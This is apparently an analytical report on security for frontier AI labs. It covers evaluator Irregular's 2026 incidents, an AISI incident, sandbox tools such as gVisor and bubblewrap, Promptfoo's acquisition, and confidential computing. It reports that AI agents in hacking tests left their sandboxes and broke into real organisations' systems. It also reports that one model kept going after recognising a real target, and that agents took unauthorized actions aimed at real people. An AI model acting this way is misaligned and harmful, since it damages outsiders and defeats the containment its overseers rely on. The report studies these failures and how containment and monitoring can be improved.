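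Labs wanted the results quickly. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives a typical turnaround of 48 to 72 hours for thousands of simulations or more, covering the new model and at least one older model for comparison.

### How the test machines came to be online

In these tests, a model has to find a hidden piece of information on a simulated network. Anthropic's instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but Irregular's machines were online. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and a wrong setting that neither knew about. Irregular had also given one fictional company a name that matched a real web domain. Irregular normally checks for such matches, but missed this one because the domain was not widely known.

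With the models' usual safeguards switched off for the tests, the network boundary was the main protection for anyone outside.

The reason the connection was open is less clear. In November, Irregular's head, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, saying staff had not set up the isolation controls as intended, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. But *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that the labs and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and that such tests typically had internet access.

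The two explanations need different fixes. An engineer can catch a wrong setting by trying to reach an outside website from the test machine before each run. If the lab and the tester disagree about what the setting should be, they have to settle that in writing before the check can help. Irregular now plans to document each test's setup and assumptions with its customers, which suggests that communication was at least part of the problem.

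Irregular also says the issue came from a single test scenario, while Anthropic says each of its three incidents involved a different one. The accounts may differ because Irregular's concentrates on the scenario with the unlucky company name. But if several scenarios ran on machines with the same open connection, withdrawing one would not have fixed the problem. Irregular says it has fixed all the known problems. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* noted that the company gave few details of the repairs, so outsiders cannot easily check this claim.

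### Why nobody noticed for three months

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day and had identified the three incidents by the next day. It examined 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found six in which Claude had entered real systems. Four of the six affected the same organisation. The earliest incident dated from April. Two of the three organisations had detected nothing before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its findings.

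Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so if Anthropic had read 1,000 transcripts at random, it would have had only about a 4% chance of picking one of the six. Automatic monitoring doesn't help much either, because a model in a hacking test is supposed to attack things. Irregular says existing monitoring tools flag most of this legitimate activity as a problem, and that the real intrusions usually came after hundreds of steps.

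The open connection should have been much easier to find than the intrusions. It existed whether or not a model used it, so a simple connection test before each run could have exposed it. Anthropic lists such a check, along with live monitoring of the logs, among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

### Four labs, four announcements

Anthropic told Irregular about the incidents on 27 July. Irregular told OpenAI two days later, and says it had notified all the labs concerned by the end of the month. Within eight days, OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face had led to the discovery of a separate incident involving OpenAI's models.

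| Lab | How it found out | When the public found out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own review, 24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI | From Irregular, 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | From Irregular, late July | Early August |
| Google | From Irregular, late July | 18 September |

OpenAI (2026) reported that a model had mistaken a real website for part of the test. Irregular had found no effect beyond that site's own data but had not finished its audit. Meta said its incident did not involve a sandbox escape or a sophisticated attack, according to Republic World's *Google Gemini Hacked 3 Companies in Cybersecurity Test*. Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, after the Wall Street Journal reported it. Google had considered a public announcement unnecessary because the companies suffered no damage, according to Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență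 artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, which cites the Guardian.

Not all the models stopped when they recognised that a target was real. Google says Gemini stopped in all three cases. Anthropic's newest model also stopped, but its older Opus 4.7 carried on. A tester therefore cannot count on the model to make up for a missing network boundary.

Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the separate announcements made one supplier's problem look like four labs losing control of their models. Irregular contributed by saying little at first. Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that in early August the company would not say whether any other clients had the same problem. Irregular later said it had waited for its customers' statements before giving its own account. Anthropic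 had already publicly warned other testers on 30 July, so the later delays mainly affected how well people understood what had happened.

### A government tester with a related problem

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had its own incident in the same week. Unlike Irregular, it had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorized, some of them aimed at real people. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

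AISI discovered the problem within three days, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and contained it within about an hour. It was using general security monitoring, and acknowledged that live monitoring built for the tests could have detected the problem sooner. AISI also had not told the agents what they were allowed to do on the internet. In some runs, mistakes in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules.

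About 8% of AISI's runs went wrong, compared with fewer than 0.01% of Irregular's advanced simulations. These rates don't allow a fair comparison of the two testers, because AISI's runs all used one hard challenge with an intentionally open connection, while Irregular's figure covers a much larger set of simulations.

AISI's experience suggests that correcting Irregular's settings would solve only part of the problem. Matthew Mittelsteadt, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Semafor that keeping models offline during testing was a matter of "basic control measures". The criticism is fair for a test that both sides meant to isolate. But Irregular and AISI both argue that some tests need controlled internet access, because real attackers have it. An offline test might make a dangerous model look safer than it is.

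### How a shared supplier changes the risk

Suppose three labs each use a tester that has a 5% chance of a serious failure in a given year. The table compares three separate testers, whose failures are independent, with one tester that serves all three labs.

| | Three separate testers | One shared tester |
|---|---|---|
| No lab affected | 85.7% | 95% |
| One lab affected | 13.5% | 0% |
| Two labs affected | 0.7% | 0% |
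| All three affected | 0.0125% | 5% |
| Average number of labs affected | 0.15 | 0.15 |

As with a shared security product, sharing a tester doesn't change each lab's own risk, but it makes all three labs 400 times as likely to fail together (correlated failure). It also makes a year without any failure more likely. Correlated failure matters because labs use these tests to decide whether to release a model. If a shared tester has to stop work, all the labs, rather than just one, must delay their releases, find a replacement or decide with less evidence.

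Hiring separate firms helps less if the firms work in similar ways. AISI did not use Irregular's test environment, but both tested some of the same models with safeguards switched off, and neither monitored the tests closely enough as they ran. If 2 percentage points of each tester's 5% risk came from a cause common to all testers, the three labs would fail together about 2% of the time, roughly 160 times as often as with fully independent testers. A lab that wants a second opinion should therefore look for a tester that uses different methods.

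A shared test can also mislead every lab in the same direction. In another set of tests on GLM-5.3, Irregular asked the model to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. The model's memory of the original code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models. Labs that relied on such a test could all overestimate how well their models find new flaws, and comparing their results would not reveal the error.

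The advantage of a shared supplier is that one warning and one repair can reach every customer, as they did in July. If three separate testers had the same fault, each would have to find it. If each had a 50% chance of finding it within a month and did not warn the others, the chance that all three would find it in that time would be 12.5%, compared with 50% for one shared tester.

### Did Irregular's reputation mean anything?

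Irregular had raised $80 million from investors including Sequoia, which had praised its "unprecedented access" to frontier labs. That access showed that the labs trusted the firm but was not evidence that its test machines were secure. Four of the world's best-resourced AI companies used the same environment, and none is known to have found the open connection before July. A lab that chooses a supplier because its rivals use it may wrongly assume that at least one of them has checked the supplier's security.

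The incidents are weaker evidence about suppliers of containment software. Anthropic ran these tests on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive systems, and Irregular found no evidence that anyone had breached a customer's systems or leaked its data. Before the incidents, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, had warned that giving outsiders access could lead to intellectual property theft and model manipulation. The incidents at Irregular instead harmed organisations that had nothing to do with the tests.

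The incidents also don't show that labs would do better to run all their tests themselves. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from an evaluation that OpenAI ran in its own environment. Anthropic accepts that both it and Irregular could have prevented the incidents, and says it is approaching the repairs as if the responsibility were its own. This seems the right approach for a buyer, because the lab supplies the model and decides which safeguards to switch off.

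### Pauses, repairs and stricter checks

Irregular disabled the affected test, then cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). It is having people review more of the models' actions and setting up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also wants to recheck fictional company names before each run, because someone may have registered a matching domain since the last run.

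Anthropic promised continuous monitoring of test transcripts and stricter checks on its suppliers. OpenAI said it would review how it identifies high-risk tests, approves internet access and decides when a tester must stop. Google worked with Irregular on changes to its testing processes.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. On 1 October 2026, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that it could resume most of its evaluation work after tightening internet controls, adding live monitoring and changing how it designs tests. In November, the Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments*, which advises testers to limit agents' permissions, practise emergency shutdowns and avoid relying on prompts alone. The last precaution matters because prompts can be wrong, as Anthropic's was when it told Claude there was no internet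 access.

Anthropic and AISI also each approached METR about an independent review of their incidents. METR has the relevant experience, but if both reviews go ahead, the labs and the government will be relying on one organisation to explain what went wrong.

### Contract terms for outside tests

A commentary in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, argues that testing contracts cover the individual job but not the machines it runs on. It proposes that testers keep a dated record of every run, including the version of the test environment, its actual network access, the permitted targets and the safeguards in use. It also says a tester that finds a serious fault should have to tell every customer whose runs used the faulty system, even if it found the fault during someone else's test, and that customers should be able to ask which of their past runs the fault affected.

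These terms would probably have changed little for the four labs, since Anthropic found the intrusions itself and Irregular told the other three labs within days of hearing from Anthropic. They would do more for smaller customers, which may not get answers as quickly. The terms would also require suppliers to keep logs long enough to investigate incidents discovered later. A tester that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had no record of the April incident by the time Anthropic began looking.

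The record of network access would help only if the tester measured that access. If Irregular had copied the intended setting into a log, the log might have listed the machines as offline. The tester should instead try to connect to the internet from each machine and record the result.

Contracts would also have to specify who pays when a test harms an outsider. Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did not answer Martin's questions about whether the affected organisations were considering legal action.

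### The white paper and Irregular's customers

In August Irregular promised a white paper on running hacking tests securely, including when to allow internet access, and OpenAI said it would take part. The paper does not appear to have come out by late 2026. Lahav published an 11,000-word essay in August on the future of AI security, but did not use it to explain the technical details of the failure.

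None of the four labs appears to have announced dropping Irregular. OpenAI said on 4 August that it would continue the partnership, and Anthropic said it looked forward to their joint work on security. Both statements came within days of the labs learning about the incidents, so they are weak evidence about later contracts. Irregular's October test of GLM-5.3 shows the firm is still working, but anyone can download and test that model without a lab's permission. If the labs have stayed, it could be because they are satisfied with the repairs or because few other firms could replace Irregular's scenarios quickly.

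## Open-source tools and the purchase of the firms that make them

Labs have named open-source tools in their research sandboxes, but not a containment product from a specialist firm. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used gVisor, and Anthropic also uses bubblewrap. Both tools are open source, so anyone may read, change and run the code for free. This pattern suggests that labs adopt open-source code more easily than commercial products, although they may just be more willing to mention free tools than paid ones. A lab can also buy the company that makes a tool, as OpenAI did in 2026 with the testing firm Promptfoo.

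### Which barriers free code removes

An engineer can download an open-source tool and try it the same day, without a vendor questionnaire or a contract. The tool runs on the lab's own machines and usually sends no data to its developers. The lab can read the code before using it, remove features it doesn't need, and fix bugs without waiting for a supplier.

The lab can also keep using the tool if its maker closes. In October 2025 Plandex (2025), which made a coding tool, gave customers five weeks' notice that its cloud service would close because its developer had taken a job at Promptfoo. The code stayed public on GitHub, so customers could keep running it themselves.

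But nobody is then obliged to keep the code working, and fitting it to a lab's systems can take a lot of time. gVisor developers say that when a software-engineering task fails in their sandbox, they check whether it also fails in an ordinary container, then whether the cause is a missing feature, a difference in how files behave or a timing error. They had tens of thousands of cases, too many to check entirely by hand. If 1% of 50,000 tasks failed and each failure took two hours to diagnose, an engineer would need 1,000 hours, about half a working year.

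Open-source packages can contain malicious code, as the attacks on LiteLLM and xz showed. A lab that uses free packages has to check updates itself, because it has no supplier to do so.

### How gVisor isolates a program

A program cannot open a file or use the network by itself. It has to make a system call, a request to the kernel, which is the core of the operating system. In ordinary containers, all the programs on a machine make these calls to the same Linux kernel, so a program that exploits a flaw in the kernel may take over the whole machine. gVisor puts a second kernel in between, which runs as an ordinary program without the real kernel's privileges. The gVisor introduction for security researchers describes the process:

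1. A program in the sandbox makes a system call, such as getpid, which requests the program's own identification number.
2. gVisor intercepts the call. In the default version, according to gVisor's *Platform Guide*, a Linux filter called seccomp traps the call and hands control to gVisor.
3. gVisor's own kernel, the Sentry, handles the call. For getpid, it finds the number in its own table and returns it, and the real kernel never carries out the request.
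4. Some requests need help from the real kernel. If one program in the sandbox is waiting for data from another, the Sentry may make a different, permitted call to manage the wait.
5. If the Sentry's own restrictions prevent it from handling a request, a separate process called the Gofer can help. The Gofer mostly deals with files and has slightly more privileges.

gVisor's Sentry never passes a program's system calls straight to the real kernel. To break out, an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the Linux kernel, which share no code. The developers wrote the Sentry in Go, which prevents many of the memory errors that attackers look for in kernels. But a program can't use a Linux feature until somebody has rewritten that feature for gVisor.

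gVisor does not limit what a program does with access that the sandbox already has. OpenAI's agents got out in July 2026 through a package server that their sandboxes were allowed to contact, so gVisor alone would not have stopped them. It also doesn't prevent attacks that extract secrets through side effects of a shared processor. And an attacker who controls the software that starts containers might start one without gVisor.

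### What the isolation costs in speed

gVisor (2021) published measurements by Ant, a Chinese financial technology company that uses the software. Ant timed getpid on ordinary Linux and with two methods of interception. The last two columns apply Ant's times to programs that make system calls at two assumed rates.

| Method | Time per call | Slowdown at 10,000 calls a second | Slowdown at 500,000 calls a second |
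|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Linux | 62 nanoseconds | None | None |
| gVisor with KVM, which uses the processor's virtualisation features | 830 nanoseconds | 0.8% | 38% |
| gVisor with ptrace, an older method | 6,249 nanoseconds | 6% | 309% |

Most programs today slow down less than these figures suggest. gVisor's developers noted in *Releasing Systrap* (2023) that no useful program calls getpid in a tight loop, and they introduced a faster method that is now the default. According to gVisor's *Performance Guide*, the sandbox does not slow processor instructions or ordinary memory access, and it slows a sample machine-learning job only a little. Programs that handle many small files or network requests slow down the most, and a coding agent that installs packages and runs tests probably does a lot of both.

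A lab would have to measure how much gVisor slows its own workloads, because the published performance guide is out of date. In *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results*, Junior (2026) told the project's mailing list that gVisor had handled files five to six times faster than an ordinary container in his tests. A developer replied within 11 minutes, at no charge, that the guide was about six years old and predated the faster method. He later added that something must be wrong with Junior's result.

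### Seccomp and bubblewrap

Virtual machines isolate programs strongly, but each one must start a full operating system and usually reserves memory in advance. For Claude Code, Anthropic chose a lighter sandbox that adds little delay.

Seccomp, part of Linux, limits the system calls a program may make. The permitted calls still go to the real kernel, so a flaw in any of them could give an attacker control of the whole machine. A short list of permitted calls is safer but may break the program, and some programs need such broad calls that engineers may be unable to write a secure list. Bubblewrap restricts what a program can access, for example by exposing only certain folders and blocking the network. It also relies on the shared Linux kernel. gVisor uses similar restrictions, but only as a second layer around the Sentry.

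The shared kernel matters more now that models can find many flaws in it. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), which draws on reports by CyberScoop and TechCrunch, OpenAI's new hacking model developed exploits for 948 Linux kernel vulnerabilities. Developers have since patched them. TechCrunch called them potential issues, and it is unclear how many a sandboxed program could have reached. But a lab that relies only on seccomp or bubblewrap has to install kernel patches quickly.

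### Tools from a rival and from a government

Google developed gVisor, as Northflank's *What is gVisor* notes, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both used it even though Google is a direct competitor. Neither lab would be likely to let Google run a monitor that read its agents' logs, but each runs its own copy of gVisor, so Google sees nothing of what happens inside. If Google stopped work on gVisor, the labs could keep their copies, but they would need people who could maintain a rewritten version of Linux.

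AISI, the UK government's AI tester, publishes Inspect, a framework for testing AI models, under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Each Inspect test has a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to follow and a scoring method. A lab can therefore run a government test on an unreleased model inside its own systems and report only the score. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a free tool for probing how models behave, which it built on Inspect. This shows that Anthropic's researchers use Inspect, but it does not show that the company relies on it to contain agents.

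Labs also have to decide when to update such a tool. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) lists a new release of Inspect, version 0.3.288, on 7 November. An update could change a model's score even if the model stayed the same, so a lab comparing models over several months may want to keep an old version.

### Code that labs give away

Labs also share their own security code with outsiders. The built-in sandbox in Claude Code restricts only the commands that Claude runs, while Claude Code's file tools and some add-ons run directly on the user's machine. Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime applies the same isolation to the whole program, and anyone can use it to isolate other programs.

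Anthropic still describes the runtime as a beta research preview, and its documentation shows that it takes work to use. On Linux, the runtime needs three other free packages. It lists at startup the sensitive files to protect, so it does not cover ones the agent creates later. If the settings file is missing, it starts with default limits, and Anthropic warns users not to assume their own rules have loaded. A lab's security team could handle these problems, but it would still be doing much of the integration work that a commercial product requires.

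Labs may publish only part of a tool. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner*, reports that OpenAI published the command-line program for its code-scanning product but restricted access to the scanner, so outsiders can't inspect the part that finds flaws. OpenAI has a commercial reason to restrict the scanner. Anthropic launched a similar one in February 2026, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*. A security company that wants to sell to either lab may now also have to compete with it.

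### OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo

Promptfoo began in 2024 as a free tool for testing AI applications. A developer writes a file listing test prompts, the models to try, and rules for an acceptable answer, and Promptfoo runs the tests. It can also generate attacks, such as prompts designed to make an application leak data or misuse its tools.

On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy Promptfoo and build its technology into Frontier, a platform on which businesses create and run AI agents. OpenAI did not disclose the price. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, the founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote that more than 350,000 developers had used the tool and that 130,000 used it each month. The company had grown to 23 people. The founders promised to keep the tool open source and to continue supporting models from many companies and serving their customers.

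So far OpenAI seems to have kept Promptfoo open source, as promised. By April, Promptfoo's GitHub page described the project as part of OpenAI and still under the MIT licence. It still offered side-by-side comparisons with Anthropic's models. In November, Agent Security Index listed the same licence and a new release dated 25 October, more than seven months after the announcement.

After the purchase, OpenAI (2026) said in June that it was winding down Evals, its own hosted service for testing applications, and recommended Promptfoo instead. To switch, customers have to recreate their tests by hand and check the new scoring, because some scores may differ. OpenAI planned to make existing tests read-only on 31 October and shut the service down on 30 November. Customers who had used Promptfoo from the start would have had their tests in their own files, and could have kept running them if OpenAI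 had closed Promptfoo instead.

### Access gained and independence lost

OpenAI could use Promptfoo's open-source tool without buying the company. The project claims on its GitHub page that OpenAI and Anthropic both use the tool, but it gives no details. The purchase gave OpenAI the company's team, its paying customers and control over future versions.

The purchase also gave the team access that an outside supplier would struggle to get. Webster and D'Angelo listed access to research on OpenAI's models and how they run among their reasons for joining, and as employees they can work with this research without a supplier's restrictions. But OpenAI's announcement concerns a product for business customers and does not say that the team will help contain OpenAI's own research agents.

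Other customers may trust Promptfoo less after OpenAI's purchase. Sacra's *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition* argues that businesses using models from several labs now have a reason to prefer a neutral supplier. TinyFish's *OpenAI buys Promptfoo* adds that an OpenAI model grades Promptfoo's attack tests by default, and that OpenAI has announced no formal separation between the free project and its own product. Neither offers evidence that customers have left. Customers can still read the code to look for bias, but they can't as easily tell whether OpenAI will put less effort into supporting its rivals' models.

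Independent alternatives may not stay independent either. Sacra suggests the testing company SPLX as an alternative, but Agent Security Index links SPLX to the security company Zscaler. The index also links Enkrypt AI to the software company Anaconda and says CrowdStrike has announced a deal for Dreadnode. These buyers do not compete with the labs to train frontier models, so a lab would probably object to them less as owners than to a rival lab.

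Losing other customers could also make an acquisition expensive. If one of the five labs that shared a monitor in the earlier example bought the supplier and the other four left, the buyer would have to pay the full $13 million a year on top of the purchase price. That is more than twice the annual cost of a narrower in-house tool, so the acquisition would make sense only if the buyer valued the team or the technology for other reasons. If the monitor were open source, the other four labs could keep using the last free version, but they would have to maintain it or find someone who would.

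### Who pays for free tools

Somebody has to pay the people who write and repair free software, and usually wants something in return.

| Tool | Main source of money or staff | What the funder may gain |
|---|---|---|
| gVisor | Google | Isolation for its own services |
| Inspect | The UK government | Tests that others can run and check |
| Anthropic's sandbox runtime | Anthropic | Outside checks on a boundary its product uses |
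| Promptfoo | Investors and paying customers, then OpenAI | Sales of the paid version, then features for Frontier |

Before the purchase, Promptfoo's backers included the investment firms Insight Partners and Andreessen Horowitz, whom Webster and D'Angelo thanked in their announcement. According to Sacra, the company charged for shared dashboards, access controls, compliance reports, support and sending more than 10,000 test requests a month. A frontier lab's engineers could use the free version and write any missing features themselves, so the lab might have little reason to pay even though it could afford to more easily than most users.

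Labs also have an incentive to let others pay for security work on shared tools. Suppose a thorough search for flaws in one tool costs $1.2 million and is worth $500,000 to each of five labs. The search is worth $2.5 million to the five labs together, but no lab would pay for it alone.

OpenAI paid for a search of this kind. TechCrunch put the cost of its Linux bug hunt at $1.2 million, or roughly $1,270 for each of the 948 issues. An OpenAI researcher said the company was spending significant computing power on free software "fully pro bono". OpenAI relies on Linux itself, and the results also advertised its new model, so it may have gained enough to justify paying alone. But a single search doesn't pay for years of maintenance, and it can add to the maintainers' work because somebody has to review every patch.

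### Does publishing work better than selling?

gVisor is the strongest example in favour of publishing, since two rival labs adopted it. But it also had Google's engineers behind it, whereas a small startup that published a new sandbox might go out of business before a lab trusted its code.

A fair test would compare similar tools from companies of similar size, some released as open source and some sold. After two years, researchers would record how many labs used each tool, on which systems, and how many hours their engineers spent adapting it. They would also check whether the makers could still afford to maintain it. A free tool that five labs adopted but nobody maintained might be a worse result than a paid product that two labs used.

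Adoption of free tools is hard to measure because nobody has to report using them. Download counts are a poor guide, since a lab could download a package once and copy it to 12,500 servers, while a student's automated build might download it hundreds of times a week.

A supplier could learn more about what stops labs from adopting its product by releasing the part that isolates agents for free and charging for installation and support. If labs used the free part but refused to pay for help, the obstacle would probably be the purchase. If they didn't use the free part either, something besides the price and the contract would be stopping them, and the supplier would have to find out whether the tool was too weak or too hard to fit to a lab's systems.

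## Security supplied through cloud providers and chip makers

A lab that rents computing power depends on the provider's security even if it never buys a security product. The provider guards the building, owns the servers and runs the software that separates one customer from another. Confidential computing, a newer method, lets a lab encrypt its weights so that even the provider can't read them, but the lab then has to trust the chip maker. An outside firm that works with cloud providers or chip makers could reach several labs with one product, although both build many similar products themselves.

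### What a lab inherits from its provider

A cloud provider uses a program called a hypervisor to divide each physical server into virtual machines. Normally, anyone who controls the hypervisor can read the memory of every virtual machine on the server, including any model weights in it. The provider's network equipment also keeps customers apart, so a mistake there can expose machines that the lab has configured correctly.

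Labs may also use the provider's services to manage identities and encryption keys. In 2024 OpenAI used Microsoft for both its identity system and its research cloud, so a serious break-in at Microsoft could have exposed OpenAI's accounts and machines together. Encrypting stored weights protects them less if the provider also holds the key. A technician inside the data center may also be able to remove a disk or attach a device to a server.

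A cloud provider's staff may be able to shut down, copy or reconfigure a customer's machines through administration tools even if they can't log in to them, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). Amazon designed its Nitro servers to keep its own operators out, and promises this in its service terms. Customers can't easily check such a promise themselves, but an outside party has verified this one. Administration tools are also a target for attackers, and the Foundation for American Innovation warns that a breach of these tools can spread across a whole cluster.

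### Which labs rent and which own

OpenAI has rented computing capacity from Microsoft and also works with partners on new sites. Anthropic offers Claude through the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, whose own Gemini competes with Claude. Google and Meta own large data centres. NVIDIA says that SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, works with Dell to protect model weights on customers' own premises, and that both companies use NVIDIA chips.

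Some labs also rent from neoclouds, companies that mainly rent out AI accelerators, often to a few large customers. NDTV Profit's *Explained* reports that Sharon AI, an Australian neocloud, has a five-year, $1.32 billion contract with an unnamed AI lab.

| Where the model runs | Example | What this means for an outside firm |
|---|---|---|
| A large cloud | OpenAI on Azure | The product has to work with the cloud's own security services and may compete with them |
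| A neocloud | Sharon AI's unnamed customer | The neocloud may have fewer security services of its own, and so more reason to buy |
| The lab's own data centre | Google, Meta | The firm has to persuade the lab, which can change every layer itself |
| A customer's premises | SpaceXAI with Dell | The lab needs protection from whoever operates the machine |

### How confidential computing works

Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and on the network, but a computer normally has to decrypt data to use it. Confidential computing makes the data readable only inside a protected area called a trusted execution environment. The hardware keeps everything else out, including the hypervisor and the operating system, and turns off debugging tools that could look inside.

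Before the lab sends any secrets, it needs proof that the protected area is genuine and runs the right program. Attestation provides this proof. As the server starts, a security chip computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of each piece of software. The hardware signs the results with a key that only it holds. A verifier then compares the fingerprints with the expected ones, which will not match if anybody has changed the software.

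NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains that the proof on its Blackwell chips has two parts. The GPU, the type of accelerator NVIDIA makes, provides a report signed with a key built into it at the factory. The server's main processor, which Intel or AMD makes, provides a set of measurements. NVIDIA runs a service that checks both.

### Releasing weights to a rented server

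Suppose a lab wants to run a 1-terabyte model on a rented server with eight GPUs.

1. The lab encrypts the weights and uploads them to the provider's storage, but keeps the decryption key on its own keyserver. Anyone who copies the file gets only unreadable data.
2. The lab's engineers review a small loader program, and the keyserver stores its fingerprint.
3. The rented server starts, and its hardware records the fingerprints of the software it loads.
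4. The keyserver sends the server a random number. The server returns a signed report containing the number and the fingerprints, so an attacker cannot reuse an old report.
5. The keyserver checks the signatures, the fingerprints and the debugging settings. If an employee of the provider has altered the loader, the check fails and the keyserver sends nothing.
6. If everything matches, the keyserver sends the decryption key in a form that only the protected area can read.
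7. The loader decrypts the weights inside the protected area and passes them to the GPUs over an encrypted link. Prompts arrive and answers leave in encrypted form.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured about 10 gigabytes a second on the encrypted link to each GPU. At that speed, eight GPUs could load the terabyte in about 12.5 seconds. The server normally goes through attestation only when it starts. But if the keyserver broke, machines that had failed might be unable to rejoin a training run. At the price in the earlier example, 100,000 idle accelerators would cost $200,000 an hour, so a lab would need a very reliable keyserver, whoever ran it.

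Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is safe. The keyserver will release the key even if the reviewed loader has a flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that insecure backups of the weights could defeat the scheme. Confidential computing also does not contain an AI agent. Encrypting the sandboxes' memory would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from getting out through Artifactory.

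The protected area also keeps out monitoring tools, as the virtual machine in Anthropic's Cowork did. Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's profiling software is designed to turn off detailed tracing in confidential mode. An outside detection product would probably have to run inside the protected area, and the lab would have to review and fingerprint every update. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, ranks confidential computing fourth in importance and lists monitoring among the issues designers have to work out.

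### Limits against the most capable attackers

Blackwell's protection depends partly on the main processor. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues point out that the GPU relies on the processor's protected area to isolate its memory and check its code. An attacker who broke Intel's or AMD's protection might therefore also reach data on NVIDIA's chip. The draft standard calls for accelerators that can block access from the rest of the server on their own. It also warns that an attacker could leak data by combining several approved operations that are harmless individually.

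Chip makers' commercial threat models also exclude physical attacks. The 2026 survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains that designers have given up some physical protection to keep overhead very low, so cloud providers still have to guard the hardware. A lab that uses confidential computing needs to trust the provider's administrators less, but it still has to trust the provider's guards and technicians. RAND recommends protection against physical attacks for SL4 and SL5, so current commercial chips fall short.

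Outsiders also struggle to check the design. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) found that NVIDIA leaves many technical details undefined. It also concluded that NVIDIA's choice to let existing programs run unchanged made the system more complex and gave attackers more possible entry points.

NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protected area to a rack of 72 GPUs, 36 NVIDIA CPUs and the links between them, whereas the Blackwell servers that NVIDIA describes cover up to eight GPUs. A lab using the new system would no longer have to trust Intel or AMD for this protection, but it would still have to trust the CPUs, which are part of the protected area. NVIDIA does not claim on its product page that the system protects against physical attack.

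Later chips could close these gaps, but new security features take years to develop. Thiergart and colleagues therefore urge labs to negotiate with chip makers before a design is final. They want labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but list as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available by then. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that buyers have little leverage because so few companies make this hardware. A small security firm would have even less leverage.

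### What encryption costs in speed

Verma and Drean (2026) tested Blackwell and the older Hopper chips in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* Their company, Tinfoil, runs all its models in confidential mode. The table compares their results with those of NVIDIA and of Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai.

| Test | Slowdown when running models | Loss of speed in training |
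|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 1–7.5% | Not reported |
| Asad and Grunseid | About 1–3% with careful configuration, 30–40% with standard software | 10–13% |
| Verma and Drean | About 1% with adapted software, from 30% to over 100% without | 18–32% |

NVIDIA, like Asad and Grunseid, mainly reports lost throughput, while Verma and Drean report the added delay between tokens. All three tests come from companies with an interest in the technology, and Asad and Grunseid did not check whether the protection works. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly stable loss of throughput on the older H100 chip, but the larger of the two models tested reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests.

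In confidential mode, calculations inside the GPU run at almost full speed, and nearly all the delay comes from encrypted communication. Asad and Grunseid found that sending one command to the GPU took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode, up from 3.45. In a test program that sent about 180 commands per step, confidential mode made each step take 2.41 times as long, but only 1.04 times as long when the program recorded the whole sequence and sent it as one command. A specialist who can make such changes could save a lab a lot of money.

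Training is harder to speed up because the GPUs constantly exchange encrypted results. If the $432 million training run in the earlier example lost 10% of its speed, it would cost another $48 million. Verma and Drean measured a 21% loss when fine-tuning one model on Blackwell chips, and a loss that large would add $115 million. These tests used a single server with eight GPUs, and a cluster that also had to encrypt traffic between servers might lose more speed. Labs may therefore accept confidential computing for serving customers well before training, although a thief could steal the weights at either stage.

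### Did Anthropic's 2025 design lead to deployment?

In June 2025, Anthropic and Pattern Labs, the testing firm later renamed Irregular, published principles for running models with confidential computing. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) says the company was working on its own such system. Most of the software would stay outside the protected area, where engineers could change it often. Only a small loader in a separate virtual machine would handle unencrypted weights, and it would accept only programs that several engineers had reviewed. Because some accelerators did not yet fully support confidential computing, Anthropic would still rely on its providers to secure the buildings and the hypervisor.

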